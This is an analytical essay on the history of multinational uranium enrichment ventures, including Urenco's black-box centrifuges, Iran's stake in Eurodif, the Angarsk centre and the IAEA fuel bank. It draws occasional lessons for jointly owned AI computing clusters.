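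France joined later and accepted stricter terms than Britain, although it too had nuclear weapons. The Treaty of Cardiff obliges France to ensure that no plant on its territory uses the technology to make weapons-grade uranium for weapons. Every French plant with ETC's technology must also stay under IAEA safeguards. The four governments did not extend these rules to Britain when they signed the treaty in 2005. Even the French rules prohibit only use for weapons, so they do not prevent Georges Besse II from supplying the French navy.

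The founders of a consortium can forbid specific uses, as the Almelo treaty does with commercial enrichment and nuclear weapons, and leave members free to do anything else. Or they can list permitted uses and require consent for everything else, as Article IV does for shared information. The first approach is weaker. If members of a jointly owned AI cluster promised only not to sell the model outside the partnership, each member's armed forces could still run a copy without breaking the promise.

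The stronger wording may be hard to get from the states that matter most. A government that already has a military AI programme could demand an exemption before joining, much as Britain reportedly did in 1970. Its partners would then have to decide whether its money, chips and expertise were worth the exemption. If they granted it, they would do better to write it into the treaty and require the member to give notice before using it, to avoid a dispute decades later over what the founders agreed.

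## Can a state host a plant without learning its secrets?

Members can rely more on a state's promise not to misuse shared technology if that state cannot build the equipment itself. Urenco's plant in New Mexico and the French plant Georges Besse II both use centrifuges whose makers have largely kept the design secret from the host state. This arrangement, known as black-box transfer, protects well against copying, but it would do little to stop a host from seizing the machines and running them.

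### What the plant's operator can see

The most sensitive parts of a centrifuge, such as the rotor, its bearings and the scoops that draw off the gas, sit inside an outer casing. In a black-box transfer, the supplier designs and makes these parts in its own factories, then assembles the machines at the plant. The operator feeds in uranium gas and collects the product without opening the casing. Glaser (2009), in *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, considers the design well protected, partly because the machines need no maintenance, so nobody at the plant has a reason to look inside one.

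Even seeing inside a centrifuge would not be enough to copy it, because reliable centrifuges depend on manufacturing techniques and fine tolerances that are invisible in the finished parts. Countries have typically needed 15 to 20 years to develop their own, and outside help seems to have shortened this by only a few years. By contrast, anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them exactly.

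The operator still learns a good deal. It can work out how fast each machine's rotor spins, how much gas the machine takes in and how well it separates isotopes, all of which suppliers treat as confidential. It can also see most of the principles behind the cascades' layout, and over time its staff learn to run a modern plant.

### A company that keeps secrets from its owners

In 2003 Urenco moved its centrifuge business into a separate company, ETC. According to the European Commission's *Areva/Urenco/ETC JV* (2004), a decision approving the venture on competition grounds, Urenco gave ETC the factories, technology, money and staff to design and make centrifuges. Areva, the French state-controlled company now called Orano, agreed to buy half. Each owner appoints the same number of directors, and either group can veto strategic decisions such as the budget. ETC sells centrifuges to both owners,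 which compete to sell enrichment.

France needed the centrifuges. Its old plant, run by Eurodif, relied on gaseous diffusion and used the entire electrical output of three of the four reactors at the neighbouring power station. Centrifuges use about a fiftieth of the energy, but the French atomic energy commission had stopped its own centrifuge research in 1978, and Areva and Urenco estimated that starting again would take 10 to 15 years.

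Areva therefore settled for a licence to use the technology. Pintat (2005), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des Affaires étrangères*, told the French Senate that the licence was not a transfer of technology. Areva expected to spend about €3 billion on Georges Besse II, more than half of it on centrifuges that ETC made in Germany and the Netherlands and assembled in France. Areva also agreed to pay a royalty based on the capacity of the machines it received.

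Article VII of the Treaty of Cardiff, as published by the UK Government, requires the four governments to ensure that owning ETC's shares, directly or indirectly, gives nobody access to its classified information. The rule applies even to a half owner such as Urenco, and Glaser notes that Urenco's own European plants have in many respects been black boxes since ETC was created. Russia's enrichment centre at Angarsk separates ownership from knowledge more simply, by leaving the enrichment plant out of the shared company.

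Access depends on a person's job. Anyone who handles information classified confidential or above needs a clearance from a national agency and a need to know it for their work. People from outside the four countries also need approval from a committee in which each government has a veto.

These rules still let in some French engineers. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires étrangères* (Remiller, 2005), a report to the National Assembly, lists managing clearances for French nationals working on the project among the duties the French agency would have. But the committee must also approve the site of any ETC factory, so the British, Dutch or German government can keep centrifuge manufacturing out of France.

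Accounts of what Areva received differ. Pintat says the licence covered all the know-how needed to design, build and run the new plant. Sortir du nucléaire, a French anti-nuclear group, calls the technology a black box that Areva pays dearly to use but cannot open. Both can be right if the licence covered the plant around the machines but not how to make the machines themselves.

France could have joined the Treaty of Almelo instead, but Remiller explains that some clauses did not fit the arrangement with Areva, so the treaty would have needed a major revision. The separate treaty gives France a veto over ETC's technology transfers but no say in Urenco. It runs for 30 years from July 2006, so a government can first withdraw in 2036. As under the Treaty of Almelo, the secrecy rules would still apply after a government withdrew.

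### The New Mexico plant

The United States has no share in ETC, and Urenco owns the American plant, which is in New Mexico. Urenco and its partners first applied in 1991 to build a plant in Louisiana, but gave up in 1998 after local opposition and a licensing board's refusal. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history, *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Facility Licensing*, the New Mexico plant got its licence in 2006 and started up in June 2010.

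Britain, Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Washington with the United States in July 1992, agreeing to let centrifuge technology leave Europe. The treaty allows the United States to use the centrifuges and the uranium they enrich only for peaceful, non-explosive purposes (*Gesetz zu der Vereinbarung vom 24. Juli 1992*, in Germany's law gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt, 1994).

This rule is stricter than the one for Georges Besse II, which allows submarine fuel, because such fuel is hard to call peaceful. In practice the partners may interpret "peaceful" loosely, since the Joint Committee reportedly did not object to the American tritium plan.

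The treaty also had to protect Urenco from US secrecy law, which treats some information about enrichment as "restricted data" even when it comes from a foreign company's machines. The treaty therefore gives Urenco and the three governments access to such data from the plant.

*An "Enrichment Consortium" Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma* (Nephew and Clawson, 2025) cites the New Mexico plant as a black box where Americans have no access to the technology. American officials may know more than this suggests. A 2011 agreement covers later American plants that use ETC's machines (UK Government, *Agreement between the Government of the United States of America*, 2012). Unless the governments agree otherwise, classified information for such a plant goes first to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The European governments must also give American authorities whatever they need to protect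 that information under American law.

Areva planned a plant of this kind in Idaho but never built it, and the New Mexico plant is still under the 1992 treaty. Still, a regulator can hardly license a plant it knows nothing about, so a black-box plant probably hides more from the host's engineers than from its officials.

### Leaks from the suppliers

The best-known leaks of Urenco's technology came from people who had worked for its suppliers or on its centrifuge programme, not from a host state.

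In the 1970s the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan worked in the Netherlands for FDO, a Urenco subcontractor. According to *Urenco Limited* (2004), a critical profile by the American campaign group Public Citizen, a 1980 Dutch government report found that Khan had at least tried to obtain secret information, but could not establish whether he had succeeded. Later press reports said that he had obtained detailed information about the centrifuges and taken home the names of more than 100 Western firms that could supply equipment. Nephew and Clawson say that Khan stole the designs and later provided them to Iran and Libya.

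The control over who could see the designs failed. Sealing the finished machines would have made no difference, because Khan was already inside the supply chain. Today's rules would bar a Pakistani citizen from such information unless all four governments agreed. But Remiller notes that the Treaty of Cardiff takes most of its terms from the Treaty of Almelo, so a similar rule may already have formally existed when Khan worked at FDO.

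The leaks to Iraq involved people with direct experience of the German programme. Bruno Stemmler, a centrifuge expert formerly at the German supplier MAN Technologien, told a trade magazine in 1990 that he had seen blueprints resembling Urenco's first centrifuge on a visit to Iraq two years earlier. He claimed not to know how they got there. The magazine reported that German investigators suspected Stemmler and another former employee. In 1999 a German court convicted Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former senior technician in Urenco's centrifuge programme, of treason. Public Citizen took these details from press reports.

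Vetting outsiders would not have prevented this, because the suspects' jobs had brought them close to the technology. Control over documents and know-how failed after people left. A technician whose clearance is withdrawn still remembers the work. The Treaty of Cardiff requires national agencies to investigate suspected leaks and inform the other governments, but another country may already have the drawings by then.

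With a black box, the enrichment plants no longer need to hold the design, so it can leak from fewer places, although factories, laboratories and subcontractors still need to hold it.

### Running seized machines

A host can use a centrifuge without knowing how to make one. To switch a fuel plant to weapons-grade uranium, the host's engineers would need to understand how the machines behave and how cascades are laid out, and a black-box arrangement does not hide that knowledge.

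By Holdren's figures, turning 5% reactor fuel into enough weapons-grade uranium for a gun-type bomb takes about 2,900 separative work units. If a country without nuclear weapons hosted a plant as large as the one in New Mexico and had a tonne of such fuel material, one hundredth of the plant's centrifuges could do this work in about three weeks, once engineers had reconnected them.

The supplier could respond by refusing to send more machines or parts. The host then couldn't expand the plant or replace failed centrifuges, but the machines run without maintenance, so the refusal would take years to have much effect. Even if one in twenty broke down each year, more than three-quarters would still be working after five years. A lack of spares could eventually ruin a commercial enrichment business or limit the size of an arsenal, but it would take effect too late to prevent the first bombs.

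The host would be more vulnerable to its own mistakes. In 1968 the Dutch lost 70 test centrifuges at once when they imploded. A host that wrecked a cascade while reconnecting it could not order another. But it would have so many spare machines that it could withstand several failures.

Nephew and Clawson conclude that foreign operation offers almost no protection against a determined host. They were responding to reports that the United States had proposed a regional enrichment consortium to Iran in May 2025. They argue that negotiators should judge any centrifuges in Iran as if the Iranian government could seize and use them, no matter who runs them at first. Foreign staff would not prevent a seizure, and even American inspectors could become hostages.

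*Iran as a Pioneer Case for Multilateral Nuclear Arrangements* (Thomson and Forden, 2006) proposed that Iran and Western governments jointly own and run a plant in Iran. Western technicians would work there around the clock, so Iran could not secretly divert uranium or use the machines for military purposes. In a later open letter, Thomson replied to the objection that Iran might expropriate the plant. He argued that international staff would make this harder, and that black-box machines would be harder to reverse engineer.

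This reply is convincing about secret diversion and copying but weak about open seizure, which requires no reverse engineering. Foreign technicians could still warn their governments, but in the example above those governments would have only weeks to act.

However, Nephew and Clawson go too far when they say that a consortium should make no difference to the assessment of risk. If a host seizes a black-box plant, other governments know where the centrifuges are and can watch or attack the site. Moving the machines to a hidden site would be difficult without the supplier's assembly skills. A host that can copy the centrifuges, however, can build a second plant in secret, and Glaser warns that hidden centrifuge plants are extremely difficult to detect.

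The black-box arrangement has not yet been tested in a country where seizure would matter most. When Glaser wrote in 2009, the recipients were the United States, France and China, which had bought small plants from Russia. All three already had nuclear weapons and the trust of their suppliers. The United States might gain something from seizing the New Mexico plant, since it no longer has a plant of its own that can make highly enriched uranium. But it already has a large nuclear arsenal, and it would lose its supplier of further machines.

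Glaser doubted that suppliers would accept less familiar partners, because doing so would reveal some of the suppliers' trade secrets and might help create a competitor. Suppliers could expand their own plants instead.

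## What did Iran's share in Eurodif buy?

A country can sell foreigners shares in an enrichment plant on its own soil. France did this with Eurodif, whose foreign partners invested in return for a right to enriched uranium. Iran acquired a tenth of the company and lent France a billion dollars, but never received any fuel.

### A French plant with foreign shareholders

Eurodif began as a plan for a European company. According to Genton's (1980) report to the French Senate, *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères*, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands joined the first discussions but left to develop centrifuges together. France had already mastered gaseous diffusion and wanted to use it instead. Sweden withdrew in 1974 and sold its share to Iran. That left France, Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran as partners in an ordinary company under French private law.

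The founders argued hard over where to build the plant. Belgium and Italy offered sites at least as good as the French one, and Italy also offered larger tax breaks. France won because its atomic energy commission was promoting the project and owned the process. The plant was built at Tricastin in the Rhône valley for about 15 billion francs, and French firms received three-quarters of the orders. Hosting the plant also made it easier for France to protect the secret design of the porous barriers.

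Another reason Genton gave for insisting on a French site was that a plant abroad would have exposed a crucial step in France's fuel supply to political risk. The other shareholders accepted that risk by investing in a plant outside their own countries.

They had few legal protections against it. Urenco's founders started with a treaty that gave each government a veto. Eurodif's governments had no convention on their rights and duties until March 1980, more than six years after the company's founding. That convention dealt mainly with taxes and with controls against the spread of nuclear weapons. Only France, Belgium and Spain signed it at first. Italy agreed to join later, and Iran's position was still unclear in October 1980.

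The partners had no access to the technology either. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* points out that this made it hard for them to judge decisions about the plant, such as whether to invest in a new process.

In return for their money, they could take enriched uranium in proportion to their share of the capital. At its full capacity of 10.8 million separative work units a year, the plant could supply about a hundred reactors of 900 megawatts. In 1980 the shares and the amounts they implied were:

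| Country | Share of capital | Enrichment a year at full capacity |
|---|---|---|
| France | 51.53% | 5.6 million SWU |
| Italy | 16.25% | 1.8 million SWU |
| Spain | 11.11% | 1.2 million SWU |
| Belgium | 11.11% | 1.2 million SWU |
| Iran | 10% | 1.1 million SWU |

Iran's tenth would have been enough for about ten such reactors.

### The share, the loan and the advance payment

Iran held its 10% of Eurodif indirectly, through a joint company called Sofidif. Sofidif owned 25% of Eurodif, and Iran's atomic energy organisation owned 40% of Sofidif. Cogema, the French state's nuclear fuel company, owned the other 60% of Sofidif.

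This structure gave Cogema more power than its investment alone would have. Cogema held 36.53% of Eurodif directly and, as Sofidif's majority owner, could presumably direct the votes of another 25%, unless Cogema's agreement with Iran prevented that. Iran had a tenth of the capital but probably could not vote in Eurodif without French consent.

The billion dollars was a separate loan. France and Iran signed a broad cooperation agreement in 1974, and in February 1975 Iran agreed to lend the money to the French atomic energy commission, with the French state guaranteeing repayment. The Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court, described these contracts in *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* (1989). France had to repay the loan whether or not Iran ever bought any uranium, but it had no such duty to buy back Iran's shares. Some later summaries, such as NTI's *Iran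 Nuclear Overview*, instead treat the billion dollars as the price of the 10% stake.

In 1977 Iran paid another $180 million in advance for enrichment. It also took a 20% stake in Coredif, a company the partners set up to study a second plant, according to an American government report from that year quoted in Barzashka's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*.

### Iran cancels

The 1979 revolution brought Ayatollah Khomeini to power, and he initially had no interest in nuclear energy. Iran stopped telling Eurodif how much enrichment it wanted and paying its bills. In June it told Eurodif's board that it would not honour its purchase contracts. It also stopped paying what it owed as a shareholder, and made contradictory statements about whether it would keep its stake.

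No fuel was due yet when Iran cancelled its enrichment contract. Customers of an enrichment plant usually supply their own natural uranium, and Iran was to send its first batch in June 1980. Eurodif was to deliver the first enriched uranium in January 1981, about a year and a half after the cancellation. A 2025 commentary from the Stimson Center, an American think tank, states that the Europeans "reneged on the agreement" after the revolution, but it was Iran that cancelled the enrichment contract.

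Eurodif was still building much of the plant when it lost this customer. It estimated its losses at more than nine billion francs for 1981 to 1990. Eurodif and Sofidif began arbitration and asked a Paris commercial court to freeze the money that the French atomic energy commission owed Iran. The court agreed, and the freeze took effect in October 1979.

Iran fought the freeze for almost ten years. It argued that a foreign state's assets are immune from seizure, and in 1982 the Paris appeal court agreed and ordered the money released. The Court of Cassation overturned that ruling in 1984. It held that immunity does not protect assets a state has committed to a commercial activity when the claim arises from that activity. Since Iran's loan had paid for the enrichment plant, Eurodif could have the repayments frozen until the arbitrators decided its claim. A second appeal court applied this reasoning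 in 1986, and the Court of Cassation upheld the result in 1989.

The loan had therefore become security for claims against Iran, the lender. If Iran had kept the billion dollars in a country with no stake in the dispute, Eurodif would have found it much harder to reach.

### Repayment, hostages and a murder

The two governments negotiated while the case was still in the courts. On 29 October 1986 they initialled an agreement on partial repayment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *France to Repay Some of $1 Billion Loan From Iran* (1986). The newspaper put France's claim for lost fuel sales at $9 billion, apparently by mistaking francs for dollars.

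Pro-Iranian militiamen in Lebanon were holding eight French hostages at the time, and their demands included repayment of the loan. Both governments denied any connection, but the Christian Science Monitor's *Hope for hostages in settlement of Iranian loan* (1986) reported that French officials had repeatedly said they hoped Iran would help free the hostages once the case was settled. If the hostages did affect the negotiations, Iran's influence came from outside the consortium rather than from its shares.

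On 17 November, a young couple shot and killed Georges Besse, the chairman of the carmaker Renault and a former head of Eurodif, near his home in Paris. Nephew and Clawson write that the killers acknowledged acting at Iran's behest, and that a week after the murder France decided to repay Iran.

Other accounts do not support the first claim. *Terrorists Under the Radar* (Chevandier, 2025) attributes the murder to the French far-left group Action Directe and does not mention Iran. According to the encyclopedia article *Georges Besse*, the group presented the killing as revenge for layoffs at Renault. Its members denied responsibility at their trial, but four received life sentences. The French writer Dominique Lorentz, however, has linked the murder to the Eurodif negotiations. *Avant-propos* (2011), the preface to an issue of the French journal Annales des Mines, still described the precise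 causes as not fully explained. Iranian involvement is therefore possible but unproven.

The second claim is misleading about the order of events. The governments had initialled the repayment terms almost three weeks before Besse died. The first payment of $330 million came after the murder, and Iran's news agency announced it within a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986).

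The agreement sent the rest of the dispute to international arbitration. By September 1989 France had repaid $630 million, according to *France and Iran to Resume Financial Negotiations* (1989) in MEES, a newsletter on Middle Eastern energy and finance.

### The settlement of 1991

Iran and French companies were also in arbitration over nuclear power stations that France was to have built in Iran. In February 1991 arbitrators ordered the French reactor builder Framatome to pay Iran 550 million francs. That October Iran lost a larger case and had to pay Framatome and two other companies about 4.1 billion francs ($716 million), according to MEES's *Iran Ordered to Pay Three French Companies $700mn in Nuclear Dispute* (1991).

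At the end of the year, the governments settled the Eurodif dispute. Iran received a total of $1.6 billion for the loan and interest, and French firms received compensation, partly through an export insurer. American consumer prices were by then about two and a half times their 1975 level, so the $1.6 billion bought less than the original loan would have bought in 1975.

By then Iran wanted nuclear power again and demanded uranium under the old contract. France replied that the contract had expired in 1990. Eurodif's damages claim, drawn up by 1980, had also stopped at 1990, so France does not seem to have invented the date to avoid delivering. Iran could answer that it still owned a tenth of the company, and that the agreement on its stake had promised it uranium in the same proportion.

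Under the 1991 settlement agreements, Iran kept its shares but had no access to technology and no right to take enriched uranium, as the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) explained. Sofidif's only remaining roles were to sit on Eurodif's supervisory board and pass on Eurodif's dividends.

Iran later lost access to the dividends too. The UN Security Council's resolution 1737 froze the funds of Iran's atomic energy organisation, and in February 2007 the French prime minister issued a decree that required official permission for payments to it. In April, the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs confirmed that France was not permitting payment of the Sofidif dividend. The old plant closed in 2012.

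### The Iranian and French accounts

Iran set out its complaint in a note from its ambassador to the IAEA, which the IAEA published as *Communication datée du 1er mars 2010 reçue du Représentant permanent* (2010). The note calls it astonishing that a country that held 10% of Eurodif and had lent a billion dollars at a crucial time had never received any enriched uranium. It does not mention that Iran had cancelled its orders or that France had repaid the loan. Iranian officials also allege that France withheld the uranium under American pressure.

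France maintained that Iran had broken its contracts, received its money back and agreed in 1991 to give up its right to uranium. These claims are accurate but incomplete. Iran was already under Western sanctions when it asked for fuel, and France probably would not have delivered it even if the contract had still been in force.

The other cases in the Iranian note are better evidence for that doubt than Eurodif is. Iran says a 1982 legal ruling required the German company Siemens to hand over 110 tonnes of enriched uranium meant for the Bushehr power station. The German government refused to allow the export, and Iran sold the uranium to Urenco in 2003. Iran also accused France of holding 50 tonnes of Iranian natural uranium despite a ruling from Lausanne in Iran's favour. These are one party's descriptions of complicated disputes, but if they are right, Iran won both cases and still could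 not get the material out of the country where it was stored.

### Whose soil?

Iran has since used Eurodif as an argument for enriching uranium at home. In the mid-2000s Russia proposed a joint enrichment company on Russian territory, and Arms Control Today suggested that Iran was reluctant because of its experience with Eurodif. The environmental group Bellona reported that an Iranian official instead proposed a consortium with France, in which Eurodif and its parent company Areva could control the enrichment. During talks in 2009 about fuel for a research reactor in Tehran, Iran wanted France excluded as a supplier. The Hindu reported that Areva described Iran as a "sleeping partner" in Eurodif.

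In 2014 the United States wanted Iran to buy its reactor fuel abroad. According to Common Dreams' *Iran Reveals Proposal Ensuring Against Nuclear Breakout* (2014), Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, replied that it was "30 years too late" to ask Iran to rely on others, a reference to Eurodif. Offers of an international fuel bank did not change Iran's position either.

The idea of a consortium returned in the spring of 2025, when Iranian foreign minister Abbas Araghchi reportedly raised it with American envoy Steve Witkoff. On 31 May, Witkoff gave Iran a written proposal. Axios' *Iran could accept nuclear consortium on its soil, Iranian official says* describes a company that might include the United States, Iran, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Turkey, under IAEA monitoring. Iran would have to stop work at its underground enrichment plants and temporarily enrich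 to no more than 3%.

The proposal did not clearly say where the shared plant would be. This may have been deliberate, because it let the United States say that Iran would not enrich on its own and let Iran say that enrichment would continue. A senior Iranian official told Axios that a consortium inside Iran might be worth considering, but that one outside was "certainly doomed to fail".

Iran and the United States disagreed about where the enrichment plant should be. Iran expected a foreign host to withhold its uranium after a quarrel, while the United States had long refused to accept large-scale enrichment inside Iran, where the government could seize the plant. No voting rule could satisfy both, because the host country could ignore it.

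One plan, proposed in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, tried to get around this by splitting up the work. Iran would develop and make the centrifuges, Oman would host the plant, Saudi Arabia would convert the uranium and store the fuel, and the United Arab Emirates would house the headquarters. Iran would depend on Oman for enrichment while supplying the machines Oman needed to do it. But Iran would keep its factories and test cascades and could use them to build a plant of its own. Kobayashi (2026) notes in *The Iranian Nuclear Development Issue* that the plan does not resolve this concern.

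A regional consortium would also lack customers. Eurodif's founders expected to need fuel for large nuclear programmes. Nephew and Clawson point out that programmes in the Middle East are either too young to need more fuel or already have suppliers.

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran had reportedly already moved its stock of 60% enriched uranium. Britain, France and Germany got UN sanctions restored in September, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. In November Zarif, who was by then out of office, proposed a regional network with an enrichment consortium and mutual inspections. He did not specify the members or how they would divide the work, and according to Kobayashi the countries of the region had not begun substantive debate on the idea.

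The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in 2026. Qatar and Pakistan mediated negotiations that autumn, in which the main disputes were about Iran's own uranium and centrifuges. i24NEWS's *Draft US-Iran framework outlines possible transfer of enriched uranium to 3rd country* (2026) reported that a draft framework included sending enriched uranium to a third country. Another reported plan would have capped enrichment inside Iran at 3.67%.

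Iran would not give up custody of its enriched uranium. On 11 November the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council insisted that the uranium would stay in the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. Ten days later the foreign minister offered to negotiate about the stockpile if it stayed in Iran, according to El Plural's *Irán aceptaría un acuerdo con EEUU sobre su uranio enriquecido* (2026). The talks had stalled by then. President Trump was considering new strikes that month, and inspectors still lacked access, according to Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026).

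### What equity secures

Like Iran, Italy ordered too much enrichment. It originally held 25% of Eurodif, but its nuclear programme fell behind and it could not use its full entitlement. It refused to sign the 1980 convention until its partners agreed to reduce its stake, and they cut it to 16.25%. Italy could bargain with its share and its signature because the other members still wanted to work with it. Iran stopped paying before negotiating a way out, and its partners took it to court.

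Iran's shares gave it only a claim to dividends, which lasted until France blocked the payments. The $1.6 billion came from the loan, which Iran could have made without owning shares. The plant was on French territory and French courts froze Iran's money, so France did not have to seize anything.

The case shows that a shareholder without custody depends on the host's cooperation to receive its product, even when the company's accounts still record its stake. It does not show whether France would have cut off a partner that kept paying, because Iran cancelled first.

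A member can reduce this dependence by stockpiling its product at home. Reactor fuel keeps for years, so a few years' supply would give a government time to find another source. Members of a shared AI cluster could not stockpile computing time. They could keep copies of the model weights at home, but that would make unilateral use easy.

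## What became of international enrichment centres and fuel banks?

A country that buys reactor fuel abroad depends on its supplier's government, as Iran did in the Eurodif affair. Since 1946 governments have made many proposals to reduce this dependence by putting enrichment plants or fuel stocks under international control, but they have carried out only a few. These include a Russian company at Angarsk in Siberia, in which other states hold shares, and a store of enriched uranium in Kazakhstan owned by the IAEA.

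### The American plans of 1946

In March 1946 the US State Department published the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which a panel under David Lilienthal had written for a committee led by Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state. The report proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant able to make material for bombs. The panel doubted that inspectors could keep national plants peaceful. It accepted that a government might seize the authority's plants on its own soil, so it wanted to spread them among many countries. Other governments could then treat a seizure as a warning, and would have plants on their own territory to fall back on.

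Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN's new atomic energy commission, presented a tougher version that June. Under his plan, violators would face swift punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, and the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted governments to ban and destroy the weapons first and refused to give up its veto. Neither side gave way, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

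In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a more modest plan, under which states would deposit uranium from their stockpiles with a new international agency that would store it and distribute it for peaceful uses. That agency, the IAEA, opened in 1957, but it came to focus mainly on inspecting nuclear facilities and promoting nuclear energy. It did not sign contracts for a large stock of reactor fuel until November 2018.

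### A dozen proposals

In 2003 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, called for a new approach that would assure countries of fuel and so reduce the number of new enrichment plants. In 2005 an IAEA expert group compared guaranteeing supply, converting national plants into shared ones, and building new joint plants. The group thought the market already met most countries' needs. For example, one Finnish power station had bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies over two years.

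The group suggested that the IAEA could act as guarantor for countries that did not trust the market. The guarantee would apply only if a normal contract had failed for non-commercial reasons. In return, customers would probably have to give up enrichment of their own and accept wider inspections.

Rauf (2015), a former IAEA official, counts about 12 proposals in the four years after ElBaradei's call. Most offered guarantees of fuel supply instead of shared plants. For example, the United States proposed to set aside reactor fuel made by diluting surplus weapons uranium, and Britain offered to promise in advance not to block enrichment exports for political reasons.

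Germany proposed the most far-reaching plan, but nobody built the plant. A host state would have given the IAEA control over a piece of its territory, and a group of states would have financed a commercial enrichment plant there. The IAEA would have decided who could receive the uranium. Because the site would have been extraterritorial, the host would have lost its legal power to refuse an export licence, which is the power customers fear most. The host would still have had its army, and the plant would have depended on the host's roads and probably its electricity. The plant would also have had to find customers in a market that already had more enrichment capacity than it needed.

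None of the proposals led to a new jointly owned enrichment plant. By the end of 2011 a Russian fuel reserve, a British export guarantee and an American fuel reserve were in place, and each depended on a single supplier government.

### The Angarsk centre

Russia and Kazakhstan founded the International Uranium Enrichment Centre at Angarsk in 2007. It was meant to give member states assured access to enrichment without giving them the technology, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Russia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle*. The neighbouring enrichment plant suited this because it had never done military work and was the only one in Russia outside a closed city, where the state restricts entry.

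The centre is a Russian joint-stock company that arranges for its members to use Russian enrichment plants. It runs none of them itself, so a member owns part of an intermediary, and the centrifuges stay entirely under Russian control.

Russia's state nuclear corporation, Rosatom, began with 90% of the shares in the International Uranium Enrichment Center, and Kazakhstan with 10%. In October 2010 Ukraine bought 10% from Rosatom for 2.6 million roubles, then about $85,000, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Ukraine is a full member of the International Uranium Enrichment Center* (2010). At that price the whole company was worth less than $1 million, whereas the French enrichment plant Georges Besse II cost about €3 billion.

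Under Russian company law, ordinary decisions need a majority of the votes at a shareholders' meeting, and changes to the charter need three-quarters. Rosatom's remaining 80% was enough for both. Armenia has since joined. If it also took a 10% stake from Rosatom, the three smaller members could together block changes to the charter, but Rosatom could still make ordinary decisions alone.

Kazakhstan's experience with a separate Russian venture, the Uranium Enrichment Centre, suggests that shares matter less than the contract that comes with them. Kazatomprom, Kazakhstan's state uranium company, owned half of the venture until 2020, when it sold all but one share to Rosatom's fuel subsidiary for €90 million. The World Nuclear Association says Kazatomprom kept the last share to preserve its contractual access to enrichment. Kazakhstan also remained a member of the similarly named Angarsk centre,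 according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Kazakhstan (almost) pulls out of uranium enrichment join venture with Russia* (2020).

Russia also keeps 120 tonnes of LEU in storage at Angarsk for countries whose supply has failed. The reserve has been available since February 2011. Russia has authorised the IAEA in advance to pass the uranium on to these countries, and would deliver it to the agency at the port of St Petersburg. Because the reserve is on Russian territory, a customer still relies on Russia to deliver it as promised.

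### Ukraine's shares in a Russian company

Ukraine joined the centre through an exchange of notes with the Russian and Kazakh governments. Less than four years before Russia annexed Crimea, the Kyiv Post (2010) reported that Ukraine's state company Nuclear Fuel expected to agree "very soon" on how to buy enrichment through the centre.

Nuclear trade between the two countries continued after the annexation. Ukraine's nuclear power company, Energoatom, did not stop buying Russian fuel until 11 March 2022, according to Interfax's *Ukraine stops buying Russian nuclear fuel* (2022). By then Russia had invaded the rest of the country and, a week earlier, captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station, the largest in Europe. That August the Ukrainian government ended its 1993 nuclear power agreement with Russia, as Rubryka's *Ukraine terminates cooperation with Russia in nuclear power sector* (2022)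 reported. In 2025 it sanctioned Rosatom. One reason, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, was Rosatom's attempts to connect the captured power station to the Russian grid.

The Angarsk centre's website still lists Ukraine as a member, according to the World Nuclear Association's 2026 account. Neither Russia nor Ukraine appears to have announced a sale or confiscation of Ukraine's shares. Ukraine may therefore still own a tenth of the company, although it has sanctioned the majority owner.

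Russia had little reason to confiscate Ukraine's stake, which was worth almost nothing and gave Ukraine no access to technology and too few votes to overrule Rosatom. Ukraine lost only the assurance of enrichment, but that was its reason for joining. As with Iran and Eurodif, the customer stopped buying first, so the case does not show whether Russia would have continued to supply an enemy. Still, a country at war would be reckless to rely on its enemy for enrichment, whatever its shares entitled it to.

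Ukraine replaced the supply with enriched uranium from other countries. In November 2023 it signed a contract with Urenco for deliveries until 2035, with an option to extend to 2043 (Energoatom, 2023). In June 2026 the British government confirmed a £210 million loan guarantee for two years of these deliveries (Ministry of Energy of Ukraine, 2026), which is more than all donors together gave to the IAEA's fuel bank.

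### Who owns and who guards the IAEA's uranium

The fuel bank began in September 2006, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American foundation, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett if the IAEA could raise another $100 million. Nuclear Engineering International lists the other pledges as $49.5 million from the United States, up to €25 million from the European Union, $10 million each from Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, and $5 million from Norway. The total was roughly $150 million.

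The money bought 90 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the form in which plants enrich and store uranium. About 61 tonnes of that is uranium. A large reactor uses about 20 tonnes a year, so the stock could supply one for about three years.

Kazakhstan offered to host the bank and negotiated with the IAEA for three and a half years. Rauf blames the length of the talks on the IAEA's demands and inexperience on both sides. They signed a host agreement in August 2015, and it came into force on 31 January 2017. The uranium is at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen (also known as Ust-Kamenogorsk), in eastern Kazakhstan.

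Under the agreement for the fuel bank in Kazakhstan, the IAEA legally owns and controls the uranium, a Kazakh company with a Kazakh licence runs the warehouse, and Kazakh authorities are responsible for safety and security. Kazakhstan charges one euro a year for storage and pays for the electricity, heating and local staff. An IAEA statement from 2015 says that Kazakhstan operates the bank, while the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Final shipment of LEU arrived at the IAEA fuel bank in Kazakhstan* (2019) says that the IAEA does.

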